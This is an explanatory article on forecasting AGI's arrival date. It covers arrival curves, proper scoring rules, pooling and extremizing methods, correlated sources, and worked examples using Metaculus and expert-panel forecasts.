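# Combining prediction markets, expert surveys and language models to forecast when AGI will arrive: methods and track record

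## What a forecast of an AGI date contains and how forecasts are scored

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. No theory predicts when it will arrive, so governments, companies and individuals rely on forecasts. These come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, surveys of experts and, more recently, large language models that produce probabilities on request. Each source is a signal, and a forecast that combines several by a stated rule is an ensemble.

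On a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a rough probability. On forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, users enter probabilities instead of trading and earn points for accuracy, and the site publishes an aggregate. In an expert survey, many specialists answer the same questions at one point in time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. An LLM forecaster is a large language model that outputs probabilities for future events, often using a search tool and several runs per question.

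The argument for combining expert surveys, prediction markets and language models is that they have different faults. Grace and colleagues point out that their survey respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Market prices react faster than annual surveys, but a trader who bets on an event decades away has to tie up money until the question resolves. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the main weaknesses of markets on AGI. A language model costs little to query, but its training text probably includes much of what the surveys and markets have already published. Averaging the three sources cancels some of their errors where those errors are independent, but it doesn't remove a bias that all three share.

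### The arrival curve

A forecast of a date is a set of probabilities, one for each year. The arrival curve gives the probability that AGI has arrived by the end of each year, so it never falls. The numbers in this example are invented.

| By the end of | Probability that AGI has arrived |
|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% |
| 2032 | 25% |
| 2038 | 50% |
| 2055 | 75% |
| 2085 | 90% |
| 2100 | 92% |

The median is the year in which the curve reaches 50%, here 2038. The quartiles, at 25% and 75%, are 2032 and 2055. An 80% prediction interval leaves out 10% at each end, so it runs from 2028 to 2085, or from ten years before the median to 47 years after it. Published AGI curves are usually lopsided in this way because the arrival date cannot be in the past but could be far in the future.

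The curve reaches 92% in 2100. The remaining 8% includes both the probability that AGI comes after 2100 and the probability that it never comes, and the table does not separate them. We also can't calculate an average date, because "never" has no year to include in the average. We can still find the median as long as the curve passes 50%.

Leftover probability is easy to lose when someone quotes a headline. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI specialists, members of the public and superforecasters, generalists with high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Experts then gave dates on the assumption that this happens: a 25% chance by 2039, 50%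 by 2050 and 75% by 2065. To get an arrival curve, one has to multiply by 0.8. That gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the overall median in the late 2050s and not in 2050. The 80% interval has no upper end this century at all, because the curve never reaches 90%. (The multiplication is rough, since it combines medians from two separate questions.)

Grace and colleagues asked each survey respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve from the gamma family to the three points, and averaged the curves. A gamma curve always rises to 100% eventually, so respondents who doubt that the milestone will ever come can show this only by giving a very late date, as some did. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the same data, reports a mean answer of about 784,000 years and a median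 of 70 years for when the automation of all occupations becomes 50% likely.

Adamczewski advises against reducing such a survey to one median year and prefers to quote two points on the curve. This is sound advice because the median doesn't show how widely the probability is spread. In the survey, the chance that machines will outperform people at every task reaches 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110.

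The spread of a combined curve also differs from the disagreement among the people behind it. In Adamczewski's preferred summary, which merges the questions on tasks and occupations, the median expert gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048, but the middle half of experts gave anything from 1% to 60%. Statistical error in the average differs from both. The 2023 survey had a narrower error band than the 2022 survey because more people answered, and Grace and colleagues warn that respondents' predictions had not converged.

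### Why a bare year is hard to score

A forecast of "AGI in 2035" could give the forecaster's median, the single most likely year or the latest plausible date. If a system that many people call AGI appears in 2037, the forecast did well if 2035 was the median but failed if it was the latest plausible date. When the distribution has a long right tail, the most likely year usually falls before the median. This difference has mattered in practice. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that the widely read scenario *AI 2027* described its authors' most likely path, not their median.

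One of the nine forecasts in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) reads, in full, "AGI 2027." The editors grade each year's predictions as hits, partial hits or misses, and since 2018 they have counted 33 hits, 13 partHits and 23 misses. This holds them more accountable than most pundits, but without probabilities the hit rate doesn't distinguish easy calls from hard ones. Limited progress on global AI governance beyond voluntary commitments was a fairly safe bet, and a paper by an AI system at a major machine learning conference or workshop was a much less safe one, but each counts as one hit.

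A forecast that others can score needs a date, a probability and resolution criteria, which are the written rules that decide when and how the question settles. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028 at 35 to 65%. This forecast includes a date and probabilities, but someone will still have to judge whether a given system qualifies.

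### Capability, deployment and impact

Forecasters may mean different events by "AGI". Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when it is deployed in widely used products and workflows, and when it measurably changes productivity, labor markets or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 can both be right.

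AGI, as used so far, is a capability target. So is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the main term in the researcher surveys. Grace and colleagues define HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". HLMI sets a higher bar than AGI in one respect, because "every task" includes physical work. Full automation of labor applies the same condition to every occupation. Both definitions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so neither requires economic deployment, although Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labor as requiring deployment as well as capability. The median forecasts for the two are nonetheless almost seventy years apart, and Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents had adoption in mind despite the instruction.

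Transformative AI, defined as AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution, is an impact target, whatever skills the system has. None of these four terms refers to deployment alone, which forecasters usually forecast through narrower questions, such as what share of work tasks people do with AI assistance.

The expected gap between the capability date and the impact date is disputed. Sarma and colleagues cite research on the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption, but they also cite ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in two months. An average of a capability date and an impact date is therefore not a forecast of either event.

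### Calibration and sharpness

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, which means how close they are to 0% or 100% for yes-or-no questions and how narrow the range of years is for dates. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) explains that sharpness depends only on the forecasts, while calibration also depends on the outcomes. Forecasters usually aim to be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

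Suppose two forecasters each answer 200 questions, of which 60 resolve yes. The first gives every question a 30% chance. The second gives 90% to 50 of the questions, of which 45 resolve yes, and 10% to the other 150, of which 15 resolve yes. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second separates the questions that are likely to resolve yes from those that are not. Similarly, an AGI forecast of 2027 to 2150 is hard to fault but too wide to be much help.

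### Three scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. A rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they actually believe, and strictly proper if any other forecast has a worse expected score (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). The three rules below are all strictly proper, and lower scores are better.

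**Brier score.** For a yes-or-no question with stated probability p and outcome y (1 for yes, 0 for no):

Brier = (p − y)²

The curve in the table gives a 25% chance of AGI by the end of 2032. The score for that forecast is 0.25² = 0.0625 if AGI has not arrived by then and 0.75² = 0.5625 if it has. In the example of 200 questions, the forecaster who always gives 30% has an average score of 0.21, and the sharper one has an average of 0.09.

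Forecasters get the lowest expected squared error by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes q and states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest at p = q. For example, someone who believes 25% expects a score of 0.1875 if they state 25% and 0.21 if they state 10%. Scoring by the absolute difference between p and y would instead encourage false certainty, because the same person would expect 0.375 for stating 25% and only 0.25 for stating 0%.

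**Logarithmic score.** This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Log score = −ln p(y)

If AGI arrives by the end of 2032, the 25% forecast scores −ln 0.25 = 1.39. If not, it scores −ln 0.75 = 0.29. When the forecast is a distribution over dates, p(y) is the probability density at the actual date. The logarithmic score has no upper limit, unlike the Brier score, which cannot exceed 1. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty.

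**Continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).** This rule scores the whole arrival curve at once. With F(x) for the curve's value at time x and y for the actual date of arrival:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

The term 1{y ≤ x} is 0 before AGI arrives and 1 afterwards, so the expression under the integral is the Brier score at each moment for the question "has AGI arrived yet?" The integral adds up these scores over time, so the result is in years if time is measured in years. For a forecast with all its probability on one date, the score is the absolute error. For example, such a forecast for 2035 scores 3 if AGI arrives in 2038.

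Leftover probability causes a difficulty. Waghmare and Ziegel define the score for distributions with a finite mean, and a curve that never reaches 100% does not have one, so the sum would grow forever. The simplest repair is to stop counting at the end of 2100. For the worked number, assume that the curve in the table stays flat between its rows and that AGI arrives at the end of 2038. The stretches before arrival contribute 4 × 0.10² + 6 × 0.25² = 0.415. Those after it contribute 17 × 0.50² + 30 × 0.25² + 15 × 0.10² = 6.275. The total is about 6.7 years. The same calculation for other outcomes gives:

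| AGI arrives at the end of | CRPS of the curve | CRPS of "2035", held with certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 2038 | 6.7 years | 3 years |
| 2060 | 9.2 years | 25 years |
| not by 2100 | 33.7 years | 65 years |

The bare year wins when it happens to land close and loses badly otherwise.

The choice of rule matters because the CRPS gives credit for a near miss in time and the logarithmic score does not. Waghmare and Ziegel note that two proper rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. They also note that Metaculus uses logarithmic scores and Good Judgement Open, another forecasting platform, uses Brier scores, so scores from the two sites are not directly comparable.

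### Three claims about accuracy

People often defend an AGI forecast by saying that its method "has a good track record". They may mean that the method is accurate on other subjects, such as elections or economic data over the next few months, that it has been right about AI milestones, such as benchmark scores, or that its date for AGI is right. Evidence for each of the first two claims is only weak evidence for the next.

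A good forecasting record on other subjects has not always carried over to AI. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated it most, along with the general public. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* had suggested that this could happen because short-range questions reward forecasters for expecting little change, a habit that may fail over longer periods. In Sempere's example, a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, so it takes fifty years on average to occur. Until then, people who forecast 2% have a worse record than those who forecast roughly zero.

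The step from milestones to AGI is harder to check. A forecaster can be right about how fast benchmark scores rise but wrong about how much work remains once they reach the maximum. The basic problem, according to Sarma and colleagues, is that AGI is a one-time event that has not occurred, so nobody has a record of predicting it. Even its arrival would give each forecaster only one outcome, which is too few to measure calibration, and a lucky guess of "2035" can score better than a careful probability distribution.

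## The mathematics of combining forecasts

Suppose one source gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving within five years, a second gives 20% and a third gives 30%. The median is 20% and the mean is 17%, but the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of 9%. Because the result depends on the rule, anyone who reports a combined number has to say which rule they used and why.

### Four pooling rules

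In this section, p₁, …, pₙ are the probabilities that n sources give to the same event. The sources have positive weights w₁, …, wₙ that add up to 1. If the weights are equal, each is 1/n.

The median is the middle probability when the forecasts are sorted by size, or halfway between the middle two when n is even. It does not depend on how extreme the outer forecasts are. In the example, it would stay at 20% if the lowest forecast were 19% instead of 1%.

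The linear pool is the weighted average:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The logarithmic pool works with odds, o = p/(1 − p), so that a probability of 20% becomes odds of 0.25. It multiplies the odds together with the weights as exponents,

o = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ

and then turns the result back into a probability with p = o/(1 + o). With equal weights this is the geometric mean of the odds. Confident forecasts have much more pull here than in the linear pool. If one source gives exactly 0%, the result is 0% even if all the others give 90%.

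These three rules can also combine arrival curves, one year at a time. Quantile averaging fixes the probability instead and averages the dates. If Tᵢ(u) is the time at which source i's curve reaches probability u, the combined curve reaches u at

T(u) = w₁T₁(u) + w₂T₂(u) + … + wₙTₙ(u)

On a chart with years along the bottom and probability up the side, the linear pool averages the curves vertically and quantile averaging does so horizontally, as Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, put it. The median curve comes out the same in either direction. Quantile averaging fails where a curve has a flat stretch, because a whole range of dates then has the same probability. (For full distributions, statisticians usually define the logarithmic pool by multiplying probability densities. Multiplying odds year by year is a related method that gives a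 different curve.)

The choice between the linear and the logarithmic pool depends on why the sources disagree. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay in favour of the linear pool, considers two experts who give 1% and 10%. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 3.2%, and the plain average gives 5.5%. If one of the experts is right and you can't tell which, 5.5% is the correct answer by the ordinary rules of probability. The linear pool does worse when one expert gives a very low number because of evidence that the others lack, since it nearly ignores that evidence. In the opening example, cutting the lowest forecast from 1% to 0.01% moves the mean only from 17.0% to 16.7%. Disagreement about AGI looks more like the situation in the essay, which favours the linear pool, because people with much the same public evidence hold different theories of how much work remains.

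### Effects on the centre and the width

Two sources might give bell-shaped forecasts, each with a standard deviation of two years, one centred on 2030 and the other on 2050. The linear pool and the quantile average of these forecasts both have a mean of 2040. The linear pool has two humps and a standard deviation of about ten years, since its variance is the average variance of the inputs (4) plus the variance of their centres (100). The quantile average has a single hump around 2040 and a standard deviation of two years, so it puts nearly all its probability on dates to which both sources assign almost no probability.

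*Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) shows the same contrast, which arises because quantile averaging preserves the shape of the inputs when they are all shifted or stretched versions of one shape. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* proves more generally that averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles give the same mean, but averaging quantiles always gives the lower variance. In the paper's tests on professional forecasts of American growth and inflation, averaging quantiles performed better.

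Results differ in other fields. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, analysed 49 studies in which experts gave distributions for uncertain quantities. In 28 of them, he rejected at the 5% significance level the hypothesis that the quantile average was statistically accurate. Taylor and Meng report mixed results for electricity prices and similar accuracy for the two methods on wave heights. They propose averaging at an angle between vertical (the linear pool) and horizontal (the quantile average), with the angle fitted to past data. That is sensible for weekly Covid deaths, one of their test cases, but there is no past data on AGI's arrival for fitting the angle. Without such data, the linear pool is the safer default because its interval reflects the sources' disagreement.

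Under the Brier score and the CRPS, where lower is better, the linear pool's score equals the average score of its inputs minus a measure of their disagreement, as Krüger (2024) proves in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*. The pool therefore can't score worse than its inputs do on average, although it can easily score worse than the best of them. For example, equally weighted forecasts of 20% and 60% give a pool of 40%. If the event happens, the inputs have Brier scores of 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40, and the pool scores 0.36. If it doesn't, the inputs average 0.20 and the pool scores 0.16. The pool's score is 0.04 below the average in both cases.

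### Why a pool of calibrated forecasts is not calibrated

Two forecasters with separate evidence predict a type of event that happens half the time. Each gives either 80% or 20% and is perfectly calibrated. Both give 80% in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the cases where the event happens and in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the cases where it doesn't. So when both give 80%, the event happens 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 94% of the time, but the linear pool gives 80%.

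Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average of distinct, calibrated probability forecasts is uncalibrated and not sharp enough. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) extended the result to whole distributions in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, with a short proof. For each resolved question, the proof uses the probability that the forecaster gave to the event happening by the date it actually did. If the forecaster is calibrated, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their variance is 1/12. The linear pool's probability is the weighted average of the individual forecasters' probabilities. If these are not perfectly correlated, their average varies less than they do, so its variance is below 1/12. Too many outcomes then land near the middle of the pooled distribution, which means that its intervals are too wide.

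Switching to another rule for combining forecasts doesn't solve the problem. In the example with two forecasters, the median and the logarithmic pool also give 80%. Krüger shows that quantile averages of calibrated forecasts are also too wide, though usually by less, and fail a strict test of calibration too.

All this assumes that the individual forecasts are calibrated. Expert forecasts are often too narrow, and the width added by pooling then partly corrects them. Gneiting and Ranjan suggest that this helps explain why the linear pool does well in practice. Whether a pooled AGI curve is too wide therefore depends on how overconfident the individual curves are, and nobody has the outcomes needed to measure that.

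### Extremizing and recalibration

Extremizing moves a combined probability further from the middle. The usual formula raises the odds to a power a:

o′ = o^a, or equivalently p′ = pᵃ/(pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

With a = 1 nothing changes, and with a above 1 the probability moves towards 0% or 100%. In the example above, the correct value is a = 2, which turns odds of 4 into odds of 16 and raises the probability from 80% to 94%.

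*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives two reasons why combined forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. The first is that probabilities can't go above 100% or below 0%. If the best available probability is 99%, random errors can raise a forecast by at most one point but lower it by many, so the mean comes out too low. The median largely avoids this distortion. The second reason, which affects the median too, is that sensible forecasters who know they are missing information move their estimates toward 50%. They might say 60% when their own evidence alone might suggest more. If ten people do this and each has different evidence, their combined evidence justifies more confidence than any of them expressed. In the paper's model, forecasters shrink their log odds by a factor c, and raising the odds to the power a = 1/c undoes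 the shrinkage.

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, built a similar correction into a formula with one parameter, which leaves little room for overfitting. For quantities such as dates, Satopää and Ungar (2015) proved in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* that a weighted average of different forecasts is always suboptimal, and proposed moving the average away from the quantity's overall mean.

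The formula above moves forecasts away from 50%, but *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) argues for moving them away from the base rate. Its example is Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days, so a 40% forecast of rain is already four times the base rate. Suppose two forecasters with independent evidence both give 40%. Each one's evidence has multiplied the odds of rain by six, from 1/9 to 2/3. Together, the two pieces of evidence multiply the odds by 36, which gives odds of 4 and a probability of 80%. Extremizing away from 50% with a = 2 would instead lower the forecast to 31%.

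Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, calculated how far to move the average of experts' forecasts away from a known starting point when the overlap in the experts' information is unknown. They assume only that each further piece of information is worth less than the one before, in a formally defined sense. With many experts, the best multiplier for the average's distance from the starting point approaches √3, or about 1.7. Suppose growth averages 3% a year and three models forecast 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%, for a mean of 1.3%. Multiplying the mean's distance from 3% by √3, for illustration, would lower the estimate to 0.1%. For three experts, the plain average guarantees at least 52% of the improvement that someone with all the experts' information could achieve, and their extremized average guarantees about 60%. They find that no method does substantially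 better than averaging when the starting point is unknown. This is the case for AGI, because there is no agreed date, or probability by a given date, that a person with no evidence should start from.

Recalibration uses past outcomes instead of a theory of what forecasters know. The method that Ranjan and Gneiting propose is the beta-transformed linear pool:

F(t) = B(w₁F₁(t) + … + wₙFₙ(t))

B is the cumulative curve of a beta distribution with shape parameters α and β. With α = β = 1 it leaves the linear pool unchanged, and with α = β above 1 it narrows the distribution. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) applies the method to forecasting when a weather event will happen, a problem of the same form as AGI timing. The weights and both parameters have to come from training data. Meteorologists have plenty, but an AGI forecaster would have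 to borrow the parameters from other events, and they might not apply to AGI.

### When extremizing harms

Extremizing corrects for information that forecasters don't share. If the two forecasters in the earlier example had read the same evidence, their agreement at 80% would add no information, and the right combined forecast would be 80%. An exponent of 2 would still produce 94%, worsening the expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.18.

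In one model from Lichtendahl and colleagues, two analysts start by treating every default rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Each then looks at two borrowers, both of whom defaulted, and puts the chance that the next borrower defaults at 75%. The combined forecast should be 83% if the analysts looked at different borrowers, because four out of four defaulted, but should stay at 75% if they looked at the same two. Lichtendahl and colleagues add that shared information can even make it right to pull the average back towards the base rate. Consistent with this, Neyman and Roughgarden conclude that no fixed factor suits both fully correlated and fully independent signals.

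Overconfident inputs also reverse the correction. Baron and colleagues first found that the best exponent was above 1, but later found cases where it was below 1, presumably because the original judgments were too extreme.

Both conditions probably apply to AGI. Market traders, surveyed experts and language models' training text draw on the same benchmark results and company announcements, and individual AGI curves may well be too narrow. An exponent fitted to geopolitical questions is unsuitable for an AGI curve.

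### The effective number of independent sources

Correlation between sources also limits how much accuracy an average can gain. Suppose n sources each estimate the arrival date with an error of variance σ², and the errors of any two sources have correlation r. The variance of the average's error adds up n variances and n(n − 1) covariances:

variance = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²]/n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n

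An average of m independent sources would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent sources:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation r | 3 sources | 10 sources | 100 sources | Upper limit (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.3 | 1.88 | 2.70 | 3.26 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, the 2,778 respondents of the large researcher survey would provide only as much information as 3.3 independent respondents. Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out limits on the information from dependent sources for a broad class of cases in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and called them "remarkably low". A market, a survey and a language model with errors correlated at 0.5 provide as much information as one and a half independent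 sources.

The formula assumes that every pair of sources has the same correlation. If one source copies another, including it can make the average less accurate through double counting. Suppose two independent sources, A and B, each have variance σ², so their average has variance σ²/2. Adding a perfect copy of A makes the average two-thirds A and one-third B, which raises its variance to (4/9 + 1/9)σ² = 5σ²/9 and lowers the effective number of sources from 2 to 1.8. Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, studied how a decision maker should combine opinions that overlap in this way. Before weighting the sources, it helps to check what information each one draws on.

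### Choosing the weights

In theory, unequal weights can only help. If the forecasts are unbiased and Σ is the matrix of their error variances and covariances, the weights that give the smallest error variance are

w = Σ⁻¹1/(1ᵀΣ⁻¹1)

where 1 is a column of ones. In practice, simple averages are hard to beat, which forecasters call the forecast combination puzzle. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, review fifty years of evidence on it. In the M4 forecasting competition, for example, an equal-weight combination came third on yearly data. A study of growth and unemployment forecasts found few weighting schemes that did better than the simple average.

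The main explanation is that Σ must be estimated, and the estimates are noisy. Suppose source A has a typical error of 10 years and source B of 12 years, with correlation 0.5. The best weights are 68% and 32%, which give a pooled error of 9.3 years. Equal weights are almost as good, at 9.5 years. But if someone mistakenly estimates the correlation at 0.9, the formula gives A a weight of 129% and B a weight of minus 29%. The actual error is then 11.5 years, which is worse than using equal weights or A alone.

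Krüger shows that equal weights are optimal when all sources have the same expected score and every pair of sources disagrees by the same expected amount. Equal expected scores are a reasonable default when the track record is short. The condition on pairs always holds for two sources, because there is only one pair. It fails for a market, a survey and a language model that has read the market's forecast, because the model and the market will differ less from each other than either does from the survey. This is a reason to use unequal weights even when nobody knows which source is most accurate.

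Cooke's Classical Model is the best-known alternative to equal weights for expert judgment. *3.5.1 Averaging quantiles*, a lesson from a TU Delft course on the method, explains that the model averages the experts' distributions, not their quantiles, and favours weights based on performance. To measure performance, the analyst asks every expert seed questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. Experts earn weight if their intervals are narrow and contain the truth about as often as they should.

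Weighting sources by their accuracy on seed questions would require every source to answer the same questions. For AGI, those questions would need to be similar enough to the target for skill to carry over, and numerous enough to separate skill from luck. Questions about past AI milestones are the obvious candidates, but most resolved within a few years of the forecast, so they test a different skill from judging dates decades away. A language model might also have seen the answers in training.

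### A worked example

Two published curves show how much these choices matter. For the Metaculus question on the first general AI system, the community's quartiles are March 2028, November 2030 and October 2036. The LEAP experts' curve, adjusted for their 80% chance of AGI before 2100, reaches 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by the end of 2099.

The published points leave gaps, so the calculation needs some assumptions:

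- Both curves start at 0% at the beginning of 2027.
- Straight lines join the known points, and each LEAP year counts to its end.
- After October 2036, the remaining probability in the Metaculus curve halves every 5.9 years, as it does between the median and the upper quartile.

The table gives the calendar year in which each curve reaches 25%, 50% and 75%, with equal weights.

| Curve | 25% | 50% | 75% | Probability before 2100 |
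|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 2028 | 2030 | 2036 | over 99% (assumed) |
| LEAP | 2042 | 2058 | 2091 | 80% |
| Linear pool | 2030 | 2039 | 2059 | 90% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2032 | 2039 | 2048 | 99% |
| Quantile averaging | 2035 | 2044 | 2064 | at least 80% |

The linear pool reaches its median when M(t) + L(t) = 1, where M and L are the Metaculus and LEAP curves. This happens early in 2039, when Metaculus is at about 81% and LEAP at about 19%. The geometric mean of the odds crosses 50% on the same date, because odds of 81 to 19 and 19 to 81 multiply to 1. Quantile averaging takes the midpoint of the two medians, November 2030 and mid-2058, which gives September 2044.

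The choice of combining rule alone moves the median by more than five years and the lower quartile by five. Someone planning for an early arrival would see a 25% chance by 2030 with the linear pool, which preserves the early Metaculus dates, but only by 2035 with quantile averaging, which averages them with the later LEAP dates. Quantile averaging isn't much narrower in the middle here, with 29 years between the quartiles under both rules. The theorem that the quantile average has lower variance doesn't apply, because a curve that may never reach 100% has no mean or variance.

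The leftover probability also causes problems above 80%, where LEAP gives no date to average. If its missing 20% means "never", the quantile average can't exceed 80% either, however high the Metaculus probability is. The geometric mean of the odds has the opposite problem of nearly eliminating LEAP's leftover probability. It reaches 99% by 2100, but only because the assumed Metaculus tail gets so close to 100%.

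Even the linear pool's median depends on the shape of that tail, which can't be determined from the three Metaculus quartiles. If the remaining quarter of the probability were spread evenly from October 2036 to 2100, the median would move from early 2039 to late 2041, so "around 2040" is a fair summary. Extremizing would hide this uncertainty. An exponent of 2.5, the value Baron and colleagues use to illustrate their formula, would shrink the gap between the linear pool's quartiles from 29 years to 11 (2034 to 2045) without any new evidence about AI.

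A more basic reason for caution is that the two curves are about different events. The Metaculus question resolves when a system passes a fixed list of tests, while LEAP's panel forecasts when most of its members would agree that AGI exists, which could happen years later. Some of the gap between 2030 and 2058 therefore comes from the different definitions, and the pooled median only illustrates the arithmetic.

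In a hypothetical example, a language model with a search tool looks up the Metaculus question and returns the same quartiles as its own forecast. Adding this as a third curve, with equal weights, moves the linear pool's median from 2039 to 2035 and its upper quartile from 2059 to 2049. The median by quantile averaging moves from 2044 to 2040. The combined forecast now appears to have three sources and has a narrower interval, but it only counts Metaculus twice. Giving Metaculus and the model a quarter of the weight each, and LEAP half, returns the linear pool's median to 2039. A real model would combine what it had read with some of its own reasoning, so the right weight for it would lie between zero and a full share.

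## Prediction markets and forecasting platforms

The Metaculus curve in the worked example came from a platform where users do not bet money. Prediction markets produce prices, which a reader has to convert into probabilities.

### From a price to a probability

A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens by a stated date and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who gives the event a 60% chance values the contract at 60 cents, so they expect to profit by buying below that price or selling above it. Trading moves the price until the money on the two sides balances. A price of 44 cents therefore implies a probability of roughly 44%, though traders who are willing to risk more have more influence on the price. Exchanges also offer the opposite contract, which pays $1 if the event doesn't happen. The two contracts together cost about $1 because exactly one will pay out.

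Kalshi and Polymarket are the two largest real-money exchanges. Manifold uses a play currency called mana, so its traders lose only standing on the site when they are wrong. Real money gives traders a stronger reason to correct a bad price, but contracts that take years to settle tie up money they could use elsewhere.

### How Metaculus forms its community forecast

Metaculus keeps each user's latest forecast and ranks these from oldest (1) to newest (n). The forecast at rank i gets a weight proportional to

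e^√i

For a yes-or-no question, Metaculus's community forecast is the weighted median of users' probabilities. For a date, Metaculus averages users' full distributions using the same weights, producing a linear pool.

The weights heavily favour new forecasts. If 1,900 forecasts all still count, the newest 100 have about 70% of the total weight and the newest 200 about 91%, so far fewer people largely determine the current number than the forecaster count on the page suggests. The community forecast can move quickly after news, but it may also change only because a different group of people has come back to update.

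Users earn points once a question resolves. The question on weakly general AI is scheduled to close in 2200, so its forecasters are probably motivated more by reputation and interest in the subject than by points.

### The two Metaculus AGI questions

Metaculus has run two questions since 2020, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* and *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Each has four tests.

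| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language and knowledge | Score at least 90% on a hard version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to | Score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects |
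| Mathematics and programming | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS programming benchmark at the first attempt |
| Games and physical work | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, using a suitable robot body |

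In a Turing test, judges converse with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. The test is adversarial when the judges do their best to expose the machine. Both questions also require a single unified system rather than a bundle of specialised programs. For example, the system should be able to explain its answer to an exam problem.

The general question is harder mainly because of the Turing test and the model car. Its other two tests are old benchmarks, and OpenAI's o1 model averaged more than 90% on one of them, MMLU, in 2024.

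The forecasts have moved as follows, with the quartiles in brackets:

| Metaculus page as of | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 2026 (2025 to 2029) | |
| June 2025 | Feb 2027 (Nov 2025 to Dec 2029) | |
| 30 October 2025 | Oct 2027 | Jun 2033 (Oct 2028 to Jun 2045) |
| 20 June 2026 | Jun 2028 (Nov 2026 to Mar 2032) | Feb 2033 (Mar 2029 to Jun 2041) |
| 26 October 2026 | Sep 2027 (Sep 2026 to Nov 2029) | Nov 2030 (Mar 2028 to Oct 2036) |
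| 5 December 2026 | | Apr 2030 |

Sarma and colleagues describe a shift in forecasts of AGI's arrival from about fifty years away to about five as of 2025. The general question's median is now less than three and a half years away. Most of the recent movement came after June 2026. The median fell by 27 months in the four months to October and by another six months in the following six weeks. The gap between the quartiles also narrowed in a year, from almost 17 years to eight and a half.

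By contrast, the weak question's median forecast moved later between early 2025 and June 2026, from 2026 to mid-2028, even though AI systems improved throughout that time. The question's tests did not get harder, so forecasters had probably become more doubtful that anyone would run them and declare a pass.

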